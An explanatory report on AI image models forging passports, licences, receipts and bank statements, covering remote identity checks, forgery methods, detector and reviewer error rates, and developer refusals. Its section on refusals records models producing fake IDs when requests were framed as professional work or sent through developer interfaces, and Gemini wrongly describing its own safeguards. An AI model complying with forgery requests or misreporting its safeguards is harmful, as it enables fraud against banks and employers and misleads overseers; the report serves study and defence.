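# AI Image Models and the Forgery of Identity and Financial Documents

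## How documents prove identity and payment at a distance

AI document forgery is the use of an image model to make a false picture of a passport, driving licence, receipt, bank statement, certificate or letter. An image model is an AI system that produces or edits pictures from written instructions or example images. People forged these documents long before such systems existed, with printers, scissors and photo-editing software. Image models are useful to forgers because banks, insurers, employers and landlords now rely on pictures of documents to make decisions about people they never meet. In an image-only check, an organisation decides from the submitted picture or file, without asking the issuer or reading a chip.

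Suppose someone opens a bank account from home. The bank's app asks for a selfie, photographs of a driving licence, and a recent statement from another bank as proof of address. These are for a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which a bank or exchange uses to establish who a customer is before opening an account. The customer submits the licence and the statement through the same phone, but the two documents have little in common as evidence.

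### The steps of a remote check

The check begins when the applicant photographs the front and back of the licence, takes a selfie and types in some personal details. The GSA, a US government agency, had volunteers follow the same steps in a study of remote checks. A careful bank makes the applicant take the photographs during the session and refuses old files. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the US government's standard for such checks, requires this live capture and a test that the physical card was in front of the camera.

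Software then reads the text. On a US licence, it can also decode the barcode, which repeats the name, birth date, address and licence number, and compare these with the printed details. According to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), forgeries often fail this check because the barcode and the printed details don't match.

Software then compares the licence with the known layout. Licences of the same type and period look nearly alike, so software can learn where each field sits and which fonts belong there, and flag any departure. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, gives this similarity as one reason ID cards are a different problem from ordinary photographs.

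The bank also has to connect the card to the applicant. Face-matching software compares the portrait on the licence with the selfie. Temoshok and colleagues allow it to mistake one person for another at most once in 10,000 comparisons, and to reject the right person at most once in 100. A liveness check then tests whether a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed photo or a replayed video. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) describes one such system, which scores every video frame for signs of fakery while it asks the user to perform random actions within a time limit. Because both tests examine only the person, a forger who puts their own portrait on a false licence will pass them, and the document check has to catch the fraud.

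Temoshok and colleagues require the operator to confirm every core detail, such as name and birth date, with either an issuer like a state motor vehicle department or a regulated company whose records trace back to one. This database lookup catches invented people, but it cannot establish that the photographed card is real, and a thief with leaked records can supply details that match. For this reason, Lemonnier (2024) called database checks "no longer viable" in *A New Generation of Fake Documents Is Outrunning Conventional Anti-Fraud Capabilities*. That goes too far, and Lemonnier is a marketing director at Resistant AI, which sells the document analysis the article recommends instead.

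Some cases go to a human reviewer, who usually sees the same pictures on a screen. Temoshok and colleagues want reviewers to know the authentic layouts, the security features and the common signs of tampering, and they require reviewers to be reassessed every year.

Each step rejects some genuine users, and these losses compound. SAIC (2026), a contractor that promotes this kind of testing, reports that the US Department of Homeland Security evaluated 3,024 combinations of liveness, face-matching and document-checking products. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users. Three steps that each accept 77% of genuine users would together accept about 46% (0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.46) if their errors are independent. A bank that turns away half its genuine customers has a strong reason to loosen its checks, which also makes it easier for forgeries to pass.

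A bank statement is checked much less thoroughly. It has no portrait to match with the selfie, and every bank designs its own layout. Temoshok and colleagues treat a bank account as evidence of identity. To confirm the account, the applicant can log in and have the bank send a signed confirmation, or report the amount of a tiny test payment. Their methods do not include submitting a picture of a statement.

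### Why a picture is weaker evidence than the object

Issuers design identity documents to be hard to copy by hand or by printer. A modern licence may carry ink that changes colour with the viewing angle, a hologram, a background of fine interwoven lines (guilloché), lettering too small to read without a magnifier, and raised engraving. A border guard can tilt the card, touch it and put it under ultraviolet light. A single photograph records one angle under one light, so colour-changing ink appears as a single colour and raised engraving appears as grey shading.

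How much of a document's security detail survives depends on how it is captured. In Das and colleagues' comparison of common methods, a flatbed scanner preserves microprinting but records no movement, while a phone camera adds blur, skewed perspective and compression. Video shows how a hologram changes as the card moves, though compression damages that too. Poor images help forgers most, and Vinogradov (2026) points out in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* that below a certain quality nobody can reliably tell whether a document is genuine, because the details that distinguish real documents from fakes are lost.

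The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), a draft test standard from an industry body that works on replacing passwords, divides identity documents into five tiers. Tier 5 documents contain a chip whose data carries cryptographic proof of the issuer, which does not depend on the document's appearance. Tier 4 documents have at least three physical security features, and tier 3 documents have at least one. Tier 2 documents may have barcodes or consistent templates but nothing that prevents physical counterfeiting. Tier 1 documents have no physical security features, and the standard rates confidence in their authenticity from a digital image as "nil". The Alliance excludes the two lowest tiers from its testing programme because, it says, software working through a phone cannot detect fraud in them effectively.

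An ordinary bank statement, with a name, an address and an account number, fits the description of tier 1. A till receipt or a letter from an employer carries no more evidence of authenticity, and often less. IDs differ from these documents mainly in how much of that evidence the original contains. A photo of a licence loses much of what the issuer put there, but a receipt has hardly any to lose, so its forger only has to get the text, the arithmetic and the look of the paper right. With some IDs, a checker may also not examine the features that a photo does preserve. The FIDO Alliance warns that a document may have a feature that a given product does not check.

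### Three ways to forge the picture

Full synthesis means generating the whole image of a document without an original to copy. Vinogradov, for example, prompted a range of image models to produce driving licences and other identity documents using only written descriptions. A payment example would be a generated receipt for a restaurant meal that nobody ate.

In a local edit (also called inpainting), a model redraws one part of a genuine picture, such as a total or a name, and leaves most of the image authentic. Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues built a research collection of such fakes for *FantasyID*. They designed ID cards for imaginary issuers, printed them on plastic, photographed them with phones and scanned them with an office scanner. They then used software to swap the face or replace personal details in the images. Outside the altered area, each image is still an authentic capture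 of a physical card.

Template forgery fills a prepared copy of a real document's design with new details and a new portrait. OnlyFake, a site that sold pictures of false passports and licences for about $15 each, advertised "neural networks". Vinogradov judges from its public samples that it mostly filled in templates and may have used AI only for portraits, signatures and backgrounds. A headline about an "AI-generated passport" may therefore refer to a template forgery in which AI generated only the face.

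### What recent image models changed

In August 2024 Lemonnier wrote that nobody could yet generate a whole document from a single prompt. Forgers could generate the parts, such as a portrait, a signature or the crumpled-paper texture behind a utility bill, and assemble them. Models took longer to render text well. Many of the models Vinogradov tried produced distorted letters or characters that only resembled writing, which would ruin a forgery of a document that is mostly text.

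Legible text has since become an ordinary selling point. Mirchandani's *Canva enters the AI image generation race with Craft* (2026) lists improved text rendering among the features of a mass-market design tool's new model. In December 2026, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* reported that ChatGPT's new image generator readily made false front pages of real newspapers. Faking a front page poses much the same problem as faking a bank statement, since both need text in a layout that readers already know. However, Das and colleagues found that models still make recurring errors when they edit text in non-Latin scripts.

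Image models can also generate the scene around a document. A clean, flat image of a licence looks like a computer file, but one that shows the licence slightly tilted on a kitchen table in uneven light looks like a customer's photograph. Vinogradov tested models on this and found the scenes plausible at a glance, but closer inspection showed errors of scale and damaged fine patterns.

The larger change is that more people can now forge documents. Das and colleagues observe that tasks which once took skill with editing software now take a request in plain language. They rate the barrier to generating a whole document with AI as low to moderate, below the barrier to making AI-assisted local edits with specialised tools. Korshunov and colleagues say a realistic forgery takes minutes. Cheap, fast production also lets a forger submit hundreds of attempts, of which only a few need to succeed.

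The models still don't reproduce ink or plastic accurately. Vinogradov concludes that they imitate the general look of a document but fail on its material detail, and that an expert with a sharp image can still detect a forgery. Whether that protects the bank depends on how sharp its images are and how it checks them.

### Showing a fake to a camera, or sending a file

A forged picture can enter the check at two points. In a presentation attack, the forger shows the camera a printed card, an altered original or a screen displaying the image. In an injection attack, the forger feeds a file or video stream directly into the system, bypassing the camera.

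Software built to detect forgeries held up to a camera can fail on image files injected in place of the camera's picture. A photograph of a screen tends to show moiré, the rippling pattern that appears when two fine grids overlap, and a photograph of a print shows the printer's dots. According to Das and colleagues, much of the older research on fake IDs focused on such traces. An injected file may have none of them. Temoshok and colleagues therefore require technical controls that raise confidence that a real camera produced the picture, though they acknowledge that even live capture and liveness checks do not stop every attack.

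These defences mostly protect the licence. When a bank lets customers upload statements as files, or an employer accepts receipts by email, a forger has no camera check to get past.

### How to count the errors

The miss rate of a document check is the share of fake documents it accepts as genuine, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine documents it rejects as fake. Temoshok and colleagues cap both at 10% for automated checks of physical IDs. In a realistic mix of 1,000 applications, 20 might contain a fake. At 10% on both measures, the check would accept 2 of the fakes and reject the other 18, along with 98 of the 980 genuine documents. The rejected documents would therefore include more than five genuine ones for every fake.

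An ID checker has to be judged on both how many genuine IDs it rejects and how many fakes it accepts. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* covers a US government test of seven automated ID checkers. One product rejected only 0.6% of genuine IDs but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine IDs and still accepted over 10% of the fakes, so its strictness did little to keep fakes out. Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*, a vendor's account of its own performance in that test, reports much better rates of 0.88% and 3.15%. These figures cover fraudulent IDs in general, not specifically those made with image models.

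Most detectors produce a suspicion score, and the operator chooses the cut-off for rejection. If four genuine documents score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three fakes score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, a cut-off of 0.35 catches every fake but rejects one of the four genuine documents. Raising the cut-off to 0.65 accepts every genuine document but misses one of the three fakes. Researchers often report the AUC, which does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine document. In this example, the fake scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

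A good AUC does not tell a bank where to set the cut-off, and a cut-off that works on one set of documents may not work on the next. Korshunov and colleagues chose cut-offs for four published detectors that gave a miss rate of 10% on one part of their collection. On the test part, the detectors rejected about half of the genuine cards. (Their paper calls the miss rate a "false positive rate", because it counts genuine cards as the positives. Other authors write APCER or document false accept rate for the same quantity.)

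### The kinds of evidence

Evidence about AI-made documents comes from sources that address different questions. Some of the most quoted figures come from companies that sell detection and benefit when people are alarmed.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Laboratory tests of image models | What can the models produce, and where do they still fail? |
| Experiments with human reviewers | Can people tell the fakes from genuine documents by looking? |
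| Tests of automated detectors | How many fakes does software miss, and how many honest people does it reject? |
| Criminal cases against sellers | What did forgers actually make and sell, and how? |
| Counts from companies that check documents | How many suspected fakes turn up among their own customers, and is the number rising? |
| Reports from insurers, lenders and other recipients | Where do the fakes arrive, and what do they cost? |
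| Court records | What happens when someone offers or disputes a suspect document as evidence? |
| Studies of watermarks, provenance records and issuer checks | Which defences still work when the picture itself looks right? |

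## Tests of what image models can forge

The first widely seen tests of whether image models can forge documents were social media posts. In spring 2025, soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT an image generator based on its GPT-4o model, the Polish engineer and investor Borys Musielak used it to make a fake passport. Biometric Update's *Social buzzes with ChatGPT-generated passports and ID cards* reports his claim that the image could pass most automated KYC systems, but does not report any attempt to submit it to one. Indian users then made fake Aadhaar (national identity) and PAN (tax) cards. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT accused of enabling fake document creation* says some of these carried the faces of Sam Altman and Elon Musk. An Aadhaar card with Musk's face shows that the model can copy a layout, but posting it online does not test whether its number would pass a check.

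Receipts looked at least as good. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, posted one for a lavish meal at a real San Francisco steakhouse. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the subtotal was correct, and another user then added food stains. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* showed similar pictures of bank transfers, degrees and prescriptions. The Decoder expected the most trouble where organisations check documents only in passing, such as for small compensation claims or first-round job applications. People tend to post their best results, so these pictures show only that GPT-4o could make a good-looking document at least once.

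### How generated IDs look to a document examiner

In December 2025 Vinogradov published a more demanding test of how well generated IDs withstand close inspection by someone who knows how documents are manufactured. Vinogradov used publicly available models without retraining them. They included versions of Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Kandinsky, as well as Google's Nano Banana Pro. The models had to generate an ID from a written description, place a clean template in a realistic scene, replace a portrait, and add text in the style of an existing document.

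When given only a description, the models relied on stereotypes. Vinogradov faults several for putting bears on California driving licences, and requests for British documents produced images with Union Jacks. The cards also looked too clean, without the small scuffs that come from daily use.

Replacing the portrait left more visible flaws. On some cards, a laser engraves the portrait into the plastic, which gives a matte, high-contrast image. The models produced something closer to a greyscale digital photo with artificial grain. When Vinogradov asked for an inkjet look instead, the grain was too regular and the tiny dots that a printer leaves were missing. Even when Vinogradov confined a model to the portrait area, it damaged genuine parts of the document, smoothing the security pattern around the portrait and garbling the microprinting. Added text often had the wrong font, size or colour,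 and its edges were too smooth for ink.

Vinogradov concludes that people may overestimate the risk of AI-generated IDs that can pass a forensic examination. Most people have never studied a document's printing up close, so they mistake a plausible picture for a perfect one. This is a fair point about the models, but the same inexperience helps forgers when an untrained reviewer checks the picture.

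The study is qualitative and gives no error rates. Vinogradov picked illustrative examples and knew they were all fake, which makes flaws easier to find than in a queue of mostly genuine documents. The study also predates GPT-Image-2, which OpenAI released in April 2026 as ChatGPT Images 2.0, so its findings on lettering are probably out of date for the best current models. Its findings on ink and plastic may still hold. Nobody who tested the 2026 models describes a comparable examination of printing and materials.

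### Better text, different mistakes

Soon after the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0, a reporter used it to make more than 100 fraudulent images for The Atlantic's *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026). They included prescriptions, invoices, tax forms, vaccination cards, passports, a Chase cheque and screenshots of bank alerts. The text was now legible, and many of the remaining mistakes were in the content. One shop receipt had the correct total for the items but the wrong state tax. The map on a fake Uber receipt showed the car crossing water where there is no bridge. The reporter was sure that the barcode on an altered boarding pass would not scan. The reporter also hoped that airport security would reject the fake driving licence, but thought a hotel receptionist might accept a photo of it.

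Screenshots came out best. A genuine screenshot involves no paper, ink or lens, so the model has nothing physical to imitate.

A fake UCO Bank cheque generated by the same model spread widely in India that April, but the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bank Cheque Sparks Fraud Concerns in India* (2026) records no actual harm from it.

The most quoted figure on generated IDs comes from AI or Not, a company that sells software for detecting AI-made images. Its *AI Generates Fake IDs* (2026) describes a June test of 16 commercial models from 14 vendors. The testers made 75 attempts to generate driving licences, passports and national ID cards from 17 countries, and 69 (92%) produced an ID of any quality. Only outright refusals counted as refusals, so the 92% includes images with wrong fonts, garbled microprinting or misshapen seals, which AI or Not expects to fail a visual inspection.

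Five models produced IDs that AI or Not graded high-fidelity, meaning plausible and without noticeable defects: ChatGPT Images 2.0, Google's Nano Banana and Imagen 4 Ultra, xAI's Grok, and Recraft v4. The other eleven produced visibly flawed IDs. The company counted only the models that reached the top grade, so its results don't show how often a request to one of the five succeeds. The test was also small, with 75 attempts across 16 models, or fewer than five per model on average.

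AI or Not, which has a commercial interest in alarming results, calls its best fakes "KYC-grade". But it did not test them against a chip reader, an issuer's database, a liveness check or the checksums in a passport's machine-readable lines. It also says its own detector caught every fake, but it gives no false rejection rate, and a detector that flagged every image would get the same score.

Image models still often get non-Latin scripts wrong. Das and colleagues had image models redraw text fields on IDs 200 times, and the characters were right in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese ones and 6% of Bengali ones. Complex personal names were especially difficult. Das and colleagues also found overlapping characters, half-finished background patterns and visible blending around portraits in the face and text edits in Korshunov and colleagues' collection. The AIForge-Doc paper, which presents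 a collection of AI-edited documents, reports that few 2025 editing tools could write digits correctly.

These weaknesses probably vary a lot between models. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the image models available by October 2026. Alibaba advertises its Qwen-Image 3.0 for documents with dense multilingual text. In April, journalists at two Chinese news outlets changed portraits, names and dates on pictures of IDs through ordinary conversation with a model. They did not measure how reliably this worked.

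Wu and colleagues also highlight consistency between images. Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference images and can keep the same person recognisable across outputs. A false licence and a false staff badge can therefore show the same face, so a reviewer who compares them learns very little from the match.

### What the developers refuse

Developers' rules forbid most of these uses. In *We tested four AI models on fake IDs*, Abrar reviewed the policies of Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic for the Bangladeshi research group Dismislab and found that all four ban fraud. Abrar found no public commitment from Google or xAI that their models would always refuse to make a government ID.

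Refusals have been inconsistent. When a reporter tested ChatGPT in April 2025 for Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025), it refused to copy a New Jersey driving licence and offered a generic ID template, which the reporter found unconvincing. Biometric Update reports that after the passport posts, ChatGPT began rejecting requests for forged documents, and that some of the IDs it did make carried the word "sample". A year later, The Atlantic's reporter got the successor model to produce passports and licences.

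Abrar gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude the same sample Bangladeshi identity card, stock photo and invented personal details. Gemini and Grok altered the card without a warning, but both made mistakes. Gemini put the holder's signature in the space for the issuing authority's, and Grok stretched the photo and gave the man folded arms. ChatGPT swapped the photo but refused to change the names, then changed some of the details it had refused to change while carrying out a later request. Claude covered the old text with obvious white patches, warned repeatedly that forgery was illegal, and refused to change the signature.

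The results changed again when Abrar requested Malaysian and Arizona cards with the names and photographs of Anwar Ibrahim and Donald Trump. Claude now refused completely, and ChatGPT would not alter the personal details. Gemini and Grok made both cards. When Abrar later asked Gemini about its policy, it said it would always refuse such a request, so a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is poor evidence of how they work.

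Refusals also depend on how a user reaches the model. AI or Not found that ChatGPT and Recraft v4 refused some requests in their consumer apps but fulfilled the same requests through the developer interface, which lets customers' software call the model directly. Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* adds that these included requests for IDs showing minors. Weaker safeguards in the developer interface matter more because anyone who wanted hundreds of variants would prefer to use it. However, the testers reached it through an intermediary platform, Fal, whose settings may explain some of the gap. Refusals were also fragile, since all 16 models produced IDs when the testers presented the request as legitimate professional work.

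OpenAI publishes figures on how well its safeguards work, but none for forged documents. For its *System Card* (2026) on ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules. An automated grader judged 685 of them to be violations, and the filters caught 658 of those, or 96.1%. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, breaks the results down by type of harm. In the "wrongdoing" category, unsafe images got through on 2.86% of test prompts with one new model and 3.27% with the other, compared with 2.45% for Images 2.0. OpenAI does not consider the increase statistically significant. Forged documents presumably belong in this category, but so do many other things, so the figures do not show how often ChatGPT would refuse to draw a payslip.

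OpenAI's filters have a 96% catch rate, yet they let one reporter make more than 100 forgeries. A likely reason is that OpenAI's figure covers only images its grader counts as violations, and it is hard to tell from a request for a restaurant receipt what the user plans to do with it. A designer mocking up a menu app might ask for the same picture. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it wants to give users "as much creative freedom as possible" while enforcing its policies, and every ban on a document type would reduce that freedom.

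No developer can enforce refusals on a model that runs on the forger's own computer. Wu and colleagues cite Qwen-Image 2.1, which anyone can download and run outside Alibaba's moderation. Hosted models change faster than outsiders test them. In November, OpenAI announced more precise editing in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) and reported usage of 4 billion images a week. All the tests described here used earlier versions.

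### Looking convincing and passing a check

None of these testers submitted a picture to a working identity check. Musielak predicted that the passport would pass. AI or Not and Abrar state that they did not test verification systems, and The Atlantic's reporter could only guess who might be fooled.

Claims that fake documents have passed real identity checks come from other sources. Vinogradov cites a 2024 Bits.media article for media reports that OnlyFake images got people through checks at Coinbase, Revolut and PayPal. Das and colleagues list AI-generated documents getting past automated KYC checks among known incidents, and their example is also OnlyFake. OnlyFake seems to have worked mainly from templates, so its successes are weak evidence that a passport generated entirely by ChatGPT would pass. Vinogradov also cites a September 2025 circular from the Monetary Authority of Singapore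 for cases in which "deepfake or manipulated" IDs succeeded, but that description could equally cover IDs edited by conventional means.

Criminals have used AI-made documents where there was no formal check to pass. Fortune (2025) reported that North Korean hackers used a fake South Korean military ID in phishing emails to journalists, researchers and activists. The number of people compromised was unclear. OpenAI found a scam network using its tools to make forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations, alongside fake dating profiles and invented investment experts. The target of such a scam sees the picture during a conversation and has no genuine example to compare it with.

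Vinogradov's doubts about the models and AI or Not's alarm can both be justified, because they judged the pictures by different standards. Suppose a model generates a driving licence with a convincing layout, clean text and a natural portrait. An examiner with a sharp image would reject it after noticing that the printer's dots are missing and the fine background lines have blurred together. A reviewer with a long queue and a compressed phone photo might accept it after checking only that the name matches the application and the face matches the selfie. AI or Not's "high-fidelity" grade describes how the licence looks to such a reviewer. Vinogradov suspects that some verification platforms check little more than this general appearance.

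Even a careful examiner can check little besides the content of a receipt or payment screenshot. The state tax on The Atlantic's receipt was wrong, but a reviewer would notice only by calculating the tax. Wu and colleagues argue that realism alone does not determine the danger. In their example, a fake payment screenshot causes a loss when accounts staff accept it as proof of payment without checking the transaction records.

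## Experiments with human reviewers

The people who tested image models could only guess whom their forgeries would fool. Other researchers have shown genuine and forged pictures to lay people, loan processors and trained officials and counted their errors. Most of these reviewers missed many of the fakes, and some also rejected a large share of the genuine documents.

### The Montréal study

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested lay people on the kinds of pictures that turn up in small civil disputes, such as a cracked phone screen, a dented car or a receipt. The researchers, from the Université de Montréal, collected 200 real photographs, 20 in each of ten categories. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six image models each generated a picture from every description, producing 1,200 fakes. The researchers kept the first complete picture each time,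 whereas a forger could generate several and pick the best.

In an online experiment, 136 adults without forensic training each saw ten real and ten generated pictures, one at a time and without a zoom function. They knew that some might come from AI and could answer "real", "synthetic" or "unsure". They chose "unsure" 5.4% of the time. Of the remaining answers, 64.8% were right. People missed 34.6% of the fakes and rejected 35.8% of the real pictures.

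The reviewers' success depended mostly on which model had made the fake. The last column gives the average for four multimodal language models, which judged the same pictures.

| Image model | Fakes that people caught | Fakes that language models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
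| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |

Participants did slightly better than chance against the two strongest models, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max, although Tan and colleagues describe these results as indistinguishable from chance. Participants called real pictures synthetic only 35.8% of the time, whereas random guessing would give 50%. Averaging their accuracy on real pictures (64.2%) with their accuracy on Gemini-3-Pro-Image fakes (48.5%) gives about 56%, which is far too low to settle a dispute.

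Participants had some sense of when they were right. Accuracy rose from about 30% for answers given with a confidence of 2 out of 7 to 82% for those with a confidence of 7. Slower answers were not more accurate. The fastest fifth took about 12 seconds and were right 72.0% of the time, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 60.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues think people spent longer on the pictures they couldn't decide about, so requiring reviewers to look longer at each picture would probably not help much.

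### Why people rejected real receipts

Participants most often mistook real images for synthetic ones in the category of receipts, invoices and written lists, where they called 51.3% of the real images synthetic and missed 29.1% of the fakes. With damaged electronics, they missed fakes more often than they rejected real images, at 43.1% and 31.2% respectively.

The participants' written reasons suggest that they mistook ordinary flaws in real receipts for signs of forgery. They pointed to creases that did not seem to join up, a warped outline, or crooked text, but thermal paper often creases and warps, and cheap printers often misalign text. Tan and colleagues had also chosen real photographs with poor light, blur and bad framing, because that is what people submit in disputes. They conclude that telling reviewers to watch for odd text would not help, since the participants already did. Reviewers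 would instead need practice with genuine receipts in bad condition.

The 51.3% comes from 119 judgements of only 20 real pictures, so a few strange-looking receipts could have moved it a lot. The reported 95% interval of 42% to 60% does not fully account for the small number of pictures. Participants wrote 98% of their reasons in Chinese. If many of the receipts came from other countries, unfamiliar layouts may explain some of the suspicion.

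Even so, the rate suggests that suspicious reviewers can reject many genuine receipts. If an expenses team received 1,000 receipts, 20 of them fake, staff who judged like these participants would catch about 14 fakes and reject about 503 of the 980 genuine receipts, or roughly 35 honest claims for every fake caught. Real staff would probably grow less suspicious over time, and then they would miss more than 29% of the fakes.

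### Language models made the opposite mistake

The four language models in the Montréal study were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL. Together they made 800 judgements of real pictures without rejecting any, but they also accepted most of the fakes. Gemini 3 Flash caught 57.8% of the fakes and GPT-5.1 only 32.2%. The four models caught an average of 5.9% of the fakes made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

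An expenses team could therefore take a verdict of "synthetic" from one of these models seriously, at least on material like this, but could conclude very little from a verdict of "real". The models' stated confidence was also misleading. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it reported a confidence of 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it reported 7.

Receipts were an exception. Gemini 3 Flash judged 90.0% of the receipt images correctly, its best result for any category. It accepted all 20 real receipts, so it must have caught about 88% of the 120 fakes. People did worse on receipts than on any other category, judging 60.8% correctly.

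Using several language models together would not have helped much, because they tended to fail on the same pictures. All four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent. People's errors overlapped much less with the models'. One participant rejected a picture of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes because nobody would plate burnt food that way, while all four models confidently accepted it. Most people were right and most models wrong on 18.8% of the pictures, and the reverse was true for 10.4%. Both groups failed on another 15.2%, where combining them would not have worked. Three older programs built to detect AI images did far worse than either group, and the best caught 9.2% of the fakes.

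### Receipts that did not add up

In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied only receipts and argued that people and language models notice different things. They used GPT-4o to write the text of 935 receipts and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 to render each one as a photograph of a paper receipt. They added 300 genuine receipts from public collections. Thirty crowd workers then each rated the appearance of about 100 pictures on a scale from 1 (clearly artificial) to 5, typically spending 14 seconds on each picture.

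The workers gave the generated receipts an average score of 2.60 and the genuine ones 4.47, a wider gap than any of the five language models in the study produced. The language models gave explicit verdicts on whether a receipt was fake. The researchers did not ask the workers for verdicts, but afterwards counted every score of 3 or lower as "fake".

| Reviewer | Miss rate | False rejection rate |
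|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (inferred) | 23.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 47.0% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4 | 0.1% | 90.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.6% | 1.7% |

Claude and Gemini each beat the workers on both measures. Claude missed far fewer fakes than Gemini, but Gemini rejected fewer genuine receipts. Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to arithmetic errors in the fakes. An image model draws digits as shapes and does not calculate with them, so a receipt may list items that add up to $24.74 but show a subtotal of $24.99. Reviewers would notice only if they added up the items. Claude reported that the sum was wrong on 97.2% of the generated receipts, and Gemini did so on 85.9%.

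The explanation is plausible, but the study supports it less firmly than the paper suggests. The workers had instructions to judge only appearance, so the study does not show that people asked to check a total would miss the error. Nobody independently checked the sums either. Llama found no arithmetic errors in 89.3% of the same receipts. Grok reported wrong sums on 96.0% of them, but it also labeled nine in ten genuine receipts as fake, so its reports are weak evidence.

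Claude depended less on arithmetic than the headline finding implies. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the results without the fakes that a model had flagged on arithmetic alone. Claude's F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that were correct, fell only from 0.975 to 0.918. Other clues remained, such as placeholder addresses in "Anytown, USA".

It is unclear whether newer image models still make these errors. Nobody seems to have repeated the count on GPT-Image-2 or its successors, and Zhang and colleagues expect the clue to become less useful as models improve. The Atlantic's GPT-Image-2 receipt, with its correct total and wrong tax, is just one example. Visible flaws may also be fading. In a later test of documents that GPT-Image-2 had partly redrawn, people were right only 50.1% of the time, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds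 But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*.

Zhang's workers rejected 12.0% of genuine receipts, while Tan's participants rejected 51.3%. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this gap. Zhang's workers scored how realistic a receipt looked, and a creased receipt can look entirely realistic. Tan's participants had to decide whether AI had made the receipt, after a warning that some pictures were generated, and they faced fakes from stronger models. An employer who asks staff to look for AI-generated receipts is giving them a task closer to Tan's.

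### Loan processors and edited statements

A lender usually receives a bundle of documents, so a reviewer can compare them with one another. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined how experienced reviewers use such comparisons. The study started with 47 genuine PDFs that banks, brokerages, employers and payroll firms had issued to Simiao Ren, the first author. AI coding agents replaced the name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious applicants, producing 134 forged PDFs. The agents edited the text inside the files without using an image model, and left the issuers' layouts and every amount, date and balance unchanged.

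Three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one applicant's bundle. They knew the work was for research, but not that anyone had altered the files. They made 132 judgements, of which 115 were "clear", 15 were "suspicious" and 2 were "insufficient information". The researchers checked each stated concern against the original file. Only 14 of the 132 judgements (10.6%) contained a concern that matched a real edit.

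All 14 rested on identifying numbers that did not agree. In nine cases an account number differed between two parts of the same file. In three, a taxpayer number differed between forms, and in two, a balance letter no longer matched the statement it was meant to support. Reviewers were much better at finding a mismatch within one file than between files:

| Mismatch present | Judgements | Concerns that matched an edit |
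|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39.1%) |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6.4%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

The researchers' editing software had introduced these mismatches by accident, and the researchers knew about them but left them in. This gave the reviewers a better chance of spotting the forgeries than a consistent bundle would have, but the study did not test one. The reviewers may also have had little time, since the job was advertised as one to three hours for more than 40 files, or roughly one to four minutes each, for a fee of $25 or $30. Nobody recorded how long they took.

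None of the complaints about appearance identified an edit. In seven savings statements, reviewers thought transactions looked cropped or the background looked inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same shaded bands. Three of the 15 "suspicious" verdicts rested entirely on genuine features that an honest applicant with the same papers would also have had to explain: a large transfer from a maturing deposit, a brokerage account with a zero balance, and tax-form amounts of less than a dollar.

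The study is very small, and each of the three reviewers saw a different bundle, so their skill cannot be separated from the difficulty of the files. Every file was forged, so the study cannot measure a false rejection rate. One reviewer reported labelling mistakes and changed 18 verdicts from "suspicious" to "clear", and Ren and colleagues used the corrected version. Ren alone decided whether a concern matched an edit. According to the paper, its authors work for Scam.ai, which sells document-fraud detection and so benefits from evidence that people miss forgeries. The company also publishes the GPT4o-Receipt collection, whose corresponding author is also Ren. These limitations make 10.6% a poor estimate of the share of forgeries that underwriters catch. The finding about what the reviewers noticed is more useful, because anyone with the originals can check each concern against them.

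### What training adds

Reviewers' experience of spotting fakes is weak evidence of how many they miss, because they never find out about the ones that fooled them. For example, one practitioner told ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, that they had not yet seen an AI-generated receipt "that would genuinely fool me".

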